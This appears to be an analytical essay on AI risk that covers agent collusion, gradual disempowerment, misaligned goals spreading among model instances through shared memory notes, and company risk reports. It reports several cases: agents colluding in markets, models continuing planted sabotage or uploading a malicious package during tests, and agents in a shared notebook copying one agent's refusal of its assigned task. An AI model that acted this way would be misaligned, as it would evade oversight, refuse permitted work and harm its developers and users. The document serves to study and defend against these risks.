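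A smaller version of the problem has better evidence. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) cites market experiments in which AI agents divided products among themselves or competed less, although nobody had told them to collude. Each agent was pursuing its assigned goal, so an auditor who tested any one of them alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

Critch distinguishes two kinds of practical remedy. One is to give every agent strong preferences against harming people. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure or give competitors better ways to cooperate. Critch thinks both are valuable and probably necessary, but advises against calling the processes themselves agents, saying this would cause more confusion than it is worth. Critch also points out that some of these processes are good. For example, one proposal would have regulators compete to find better ways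 of controlling AI, so that regulation kept up with the technology whoever the regulators were.

### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's stories concern companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to the whole economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because the systems have always depended on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in the army. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, who tend to have less say.

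If AI systems did most of the work, this dependence would weaken. For forty years, the invented company that pursues 10% growth could meet its target only by selling people things they wanted, even though the target never mentioned customers. If most of its customers were automated firms, the same target and bonus formula could lead it to stop making anything for people.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. A doctrine that ruined the people who believed it used to lose its believers, which limited how much harm it could do. The limit was loose, as the witch trials show, but a doctrine that AI systems could spread by themselves would lack even this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the Sydney character as an early and mostly harmless example of a cultural pattern that survives partly because models reproduce it easily.

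These systems may not keep each other in check. For example, a government could tax the automated companies and pay everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, which would move the problem from the economy to the state. Companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. All of this could happen without any AI system scheming, even if each one did just what its user asked.

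Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this account runs in only one direction, with each loss of human influence making the next more likely and nobody organising effectively against it. Jedlička thinks this is unrealistic because people have always interpreted new technologies, argued about them and formed movements to promote or resist them. Jedlička borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it, and also suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a serious social upheaval before such AI exists.

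Nobody has shown that the outcome would return after a disturbance, as Flint's definition requires. A general strike or a strict law would be a disturbance, and the trend towards automation has not yet had to recover from many of those. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance, but argue that AI would gradually make it less effective, since a strike does little harm to a company that doesn't need its workers. Both sides could be right, in which case it matters a great deal whether people resist while they still have some leverage. People may also mobilise in defence of AI systems, as GPT-4o's users did when OpenAI tried to retire it.

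Gradual disempowerment could at least be measured. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how much of the most widely consumed content they produce. These figures would show whether people were losing influence, though not whether they could get it back. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

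### Misalignment that begins after release

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a much faster way for a goal to spread. Mallen returned to the argument in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026). It starts with a model that behaves well almost all the time. In some unusual situation, one instance (a single running copy) adopts an ambitious long-term goal, which happens so rarely that testers didn't see it before release. Most odd behaviour would end with the session, but an instance with a long-term goal has a reason to want other instances to share it, because they could then help. If the instance can affect what they read, the goal may become common among instances of the model even though its weights haven't changed.

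In Mallen's example, a model dislikes some aspect of how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does nothing important about this, but occasionally an instance leaves a note in a shared memory encouraging later instances to take the matter more seriously. Later instances read the notes and add to them, and the concern grows until it is strong enough for them to act against the developer.

Mallen considers this the most plausible way for a model to start working consistently against its developer in the near future. In the route researchers have studied most, a model acquires a bad goal during training. Such a model would have to hide the goal from nearly every test, whereas a model that acquires the goal after release has nothing to hide beforehand. Mallen also said the danger was still quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were not reliable or stealthy enough and planned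 poorly over long periods.

More testing before release would only partly help. Testers could fill a memory with invented notes, but they couldn't easily reproduce months of many instances deciding what to write down and what to keep. Anthropic encountered a related problem when it deliberately trained a model to put flaws in computer code only after several sessions with the same memory file. Its alignment audit missed the behaviour, although its monitoring system detected it. The behaviour came from the model's weights, so the exercise shows that an audit can miss something that depends on memory, but not that a memory can create a goal.

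An outside partner of Anthropic tested something closer to Mallen's concern. It gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview the record of an AI research project that someone had already begun to sabotage in small ways. This version was more than twice as likely as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to actively continue the sabotage. The set-up was artificial because the testers had supplied the sabotage themselves, but the result suggests that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at abandoning a bad plan it finds already under way.

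### Company risk reports

In the 2026 post, Mallen checked what five companies had published about the risks of particular models.

| Company and model | Assessment of the risk of losing control | Spread of misalignment during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 | No substantive analysis | Not discussed |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No substantive analysis | Not discussed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | No substantive analysis, but more evidence, such as on monitoring | Not discussed |
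| Meta, Muse Spark | An overall assessment | Not discussed |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | An overall assessment | Discussed in a section of its own |

The omission is most surprising for xAI, since Mallen's main real-world example of something like this is Grok calling itself MechaHitler.

Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking the risk from Mythos Preview was limited. A misaligned goal would have to pass between instances mostly as text, and employees or monitoring software see much of that text. If a large amount of text carrying the goal reached hundreds of instances within a few days, somebody would probably come across it. Early attempts to spread the goal might also fail but still alert the company. Anthropic also said the model didn't usually show the care or strategic skill needed to get around the company's security.

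The argument about numbers is good but incomplete. If each of 300 copies of a message had an independent 1% chance of alerting somebody, the probability that at least one would is about 95%. In practice the chances are not independent, because someone who sees nothing wrong with one copy will probably see nothing wrong with the next. The refusal in the shared notebook gives some support to both sides, since a person found it within days, but only after several agents had adopted it.

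Mallen largely agreed with Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview but thought that its main reason for reassurance, the model's limited skill, would soon no longer hold. In its overall conclusions, Anthropic discussed whether the model might have undetected bad tendencies at the start of deployment, but it took little account of whether the model's motivations would remain stable and did not address the spread of bad tendencies between instances. Mallen proposed that Anthropic discuss stability explicitly and treat spread between instances as a separate risk pathway.

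Anthropic's next major risk report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces its list of eight pathways to catastrophe in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). They include poisoning the training data of future models, undermining safety research, and running a rogue copy of the model inside the company. Spread between instances is not one of the eight, though it could contribute to several. The report describes the notebook incident elsewhere.

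The company also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the change followed incidents in cybersecurity tests and reflected greater uncertainty. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the "very low" rating.

The August report defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context. Under this definition, a note in a file can't be misaligned, although it can cause misaligned computations in the agents that read it. That seems sensible, and it avoids attributing bad intent to the note. But the definition also excludes honest mistakes. Mowshowitz relays an objection from Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, that an AI system could carelessly set up other agents and so cause a misaligned result without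 being misaligned itself. Mowshowitz also doubts that a company can show it is safe by listing eight dangers and explaining why each is under control, because the danger that occurs may not be on the list.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the newest of their models in Mallen's survey, so the survey describes what companies were covering in the first half of 2026 and does not assess their latest reports.

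### The case against a new category

Almost any stable process could qualify as an optimizer without a mind. The walkers on their way to the restaurant do, and so does a weekly meeting that continues despite attempts to cancel it. A threat model that included all such processes would be too long to use. A defender of the category can reply that threat models don't include every agent either, only those that could cause a particular harm by particular steps, and that the same filter would exclude the meeting. This is a fair reply, but a defender who makes it concedes that the decision to include something depends mostly on the steps towards harm and much less on whether it is an optimizer.

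Sceptics can also say that ordinary causes are enough to explain such behaviour. Anthropic investigated several cases in 2026 in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which people install most Python software. Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and to recklessness in pursuit of its task. Neither explanation requires a goal to have spread from one instance to another. Many other cases that look like spread can also be explained without it. A hundred agents that all try to cheat on a test may have got the idea from one another, but they may also have arrived at it separately because they were given the same test.

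An ordinary cause can start a process, however, without explaining why it continues. In the notebook case, the first agent refused because of its own reasoning about the task. Later agents also had the note, but they might have reached the same conclusion without it, because they ran on similar models and had similar work to do. Giving some agents the task without the notebook would test this. If they carried on looking for new techniques, the note was responsible for the later refusals. This suggests that it is reasonable to look beyond ordinary causes when a behaviour persists after its original cause has gone.

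The most technical objection is that selection among memories should be much weaker than selection in training. Training pushes a model's weights directly towards better scores, whereas agents with a shared memory keep some notes and neglect others, mostly according to whether the notes help with their work. Such a crude process seems unlikely to produce a sophisticated goal. Papadopoulos and colleagues let texts change without choosing the winners, and found only weak evidence that selection had improved them.

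But a simple goal can still do harm, and weak selection can add up. Suppose copies of a troublesome note make up 1 in 1,000 of the notes in a shared memory, and the ratio of those copies to other notes grows by 5% each day. The copies would make up about 0.4% of the notes after 30 days, 12% after 100 days and about 95% after 200 days. If a developer restored the memory to its original state every month, their share would never exceed about 0.4%.

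A real note would probably lose its advantage as circumstances changed, so the danger would be less regular than the example suggests. The example still shows an important difference from training, which is that a developer can delete a memory containing a bad goal but may have to retrain a model that has one in its weights. Mallen counts this among defenders' advantages. Because the model started out mostly well behaved, they can return it to that state and even ask it to help look for the problem.

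Some researchers design precautions on the assumption that a model is working against its developer from the start. Mallen also concedes to the sceptics that precautions strong enough for that case would protect against a model that turned against its developer later, so a company that had them wouldn't need to consider spread separately. Few companies could honestly claim to have such precautions. A company whose case for safety rests partly on the model's good behaviour in tests needs some reason to think that the model will still behave well after months of reading what other instances have written.

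### A monastery, a company and a memory file

The same questions apply to the three cases that opened the discussion of carrying a goal forward.

| | Benedict's Rule | The growth company | A memory file that agents pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What persists | The text and the monks' habits | A 10% target in the bonus formula, budget template and promotion criteria | An instruction that agents read at the start of each session |
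| What varies | Translations and local customs | Staff, products and ways of meeting the target | The wording, and sometimes the goal |
| What selects | Newcomers who dislike the Rule leave; communities choose which rule to adopt | The company rewards staff who meet the target; competition removes some firms | Agents save and repeat some texts and ignore others |
| Who can interrupt it | The monks and church authorities | The board, the owners and regulators | Whoever runs the agents |
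| What would show that it is happening | Monks restore the routine after a lapse, under a new abbot | Managers bring back the target after the company abolishes it | The instruction reappears after a clean-up, in agents that had no contact with its author |

The Rule doesn't belong in a threat model, because nobody has described how it would cause a catastrophe. It does fit the table as well as the others do, and it has outlasted every company and computer file. But persistence isn't a reason to think a process is harmful, though it makes a harmful process harder to stop.

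"Contaminated input" is often a good enough description of a bad instruction in the memory file. If no other agent reads the file, the instruction is a familiar security problem. The people in charge can control who writes to the file, screen what goes into it, and delete anything that shouldn't be there. Calling the instruction an optimizer wouldn't lead them to do anything else.

The precautions change when agents read what other agents write, because deleting one file may leave other copies. The people running the agents need to know which agents have read the file, clean all the copies at about the same time, and check again later. They may also want to split a large shared memory into several separate ones, so that a bad note can't reach every agent. These are precautions against something that spreads, whether or not it pursues a goal, so "replicator" is a more useful word for such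 text than "optimizer".

In the company, the natural first explanation is a bad incentive, and the first thing to try is a new bonus formula. If growth is still the overriding aim a year later, the broader view becomes useful because it prompts a search for whatever keeps restoring that aim. The old target may have survived elsewhere in the company's routines, or the cause may lie outside the company. If competitors take the business of any firm that slows down, no reform within one firm will last, and the remedy has to cover the whole industry. An economist would reach the same conclusion by talking about competition, without using the word "optimizer".

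Pierucci and colleagues would apply the industry-wide remedy to AI agents. They propose rules, external to the agents, that specify what each agent may do, what others can observe, what consequences actions will have, and how to record and review the evidence. Training an agent to dislike collusion might fail if collusion were rewarding enough, so they want to change the incentives. Such rules could themselves become one of Critch's good processes if they kept working as agents came and went. They could also go wrong the way company rules do, by rewarding agents for compliance after the rules have stopped serving their purpose.

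The notebook doesn't fit either ordinary description very well. No outsider had contaminated it, and nothing suggests that the later agents had an incentive to copy the refusal. Mallen recommends that agents with a shared memory be monitored by a copy of the model that can't read it, and this is probably the most useful precaution here. The copy would have less context on the project and might misinterpret some of what it saw. But it would judge the agents' work against the original instructions, so it might have flagged on the first day that no agent was looking for new techniques.

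Wiping the notebook every night would have stopped the refusal from spreading too, but it would also have erased an objection that somebody ought to have read. An agent that thinks its task is wrong may occasionally be right. If it can only say so in a note to its successors, the developer will learn about the disagreement by accident, as Anthropic did, or not at all. If the agent could send its objection to a person instead, that person could answer it.
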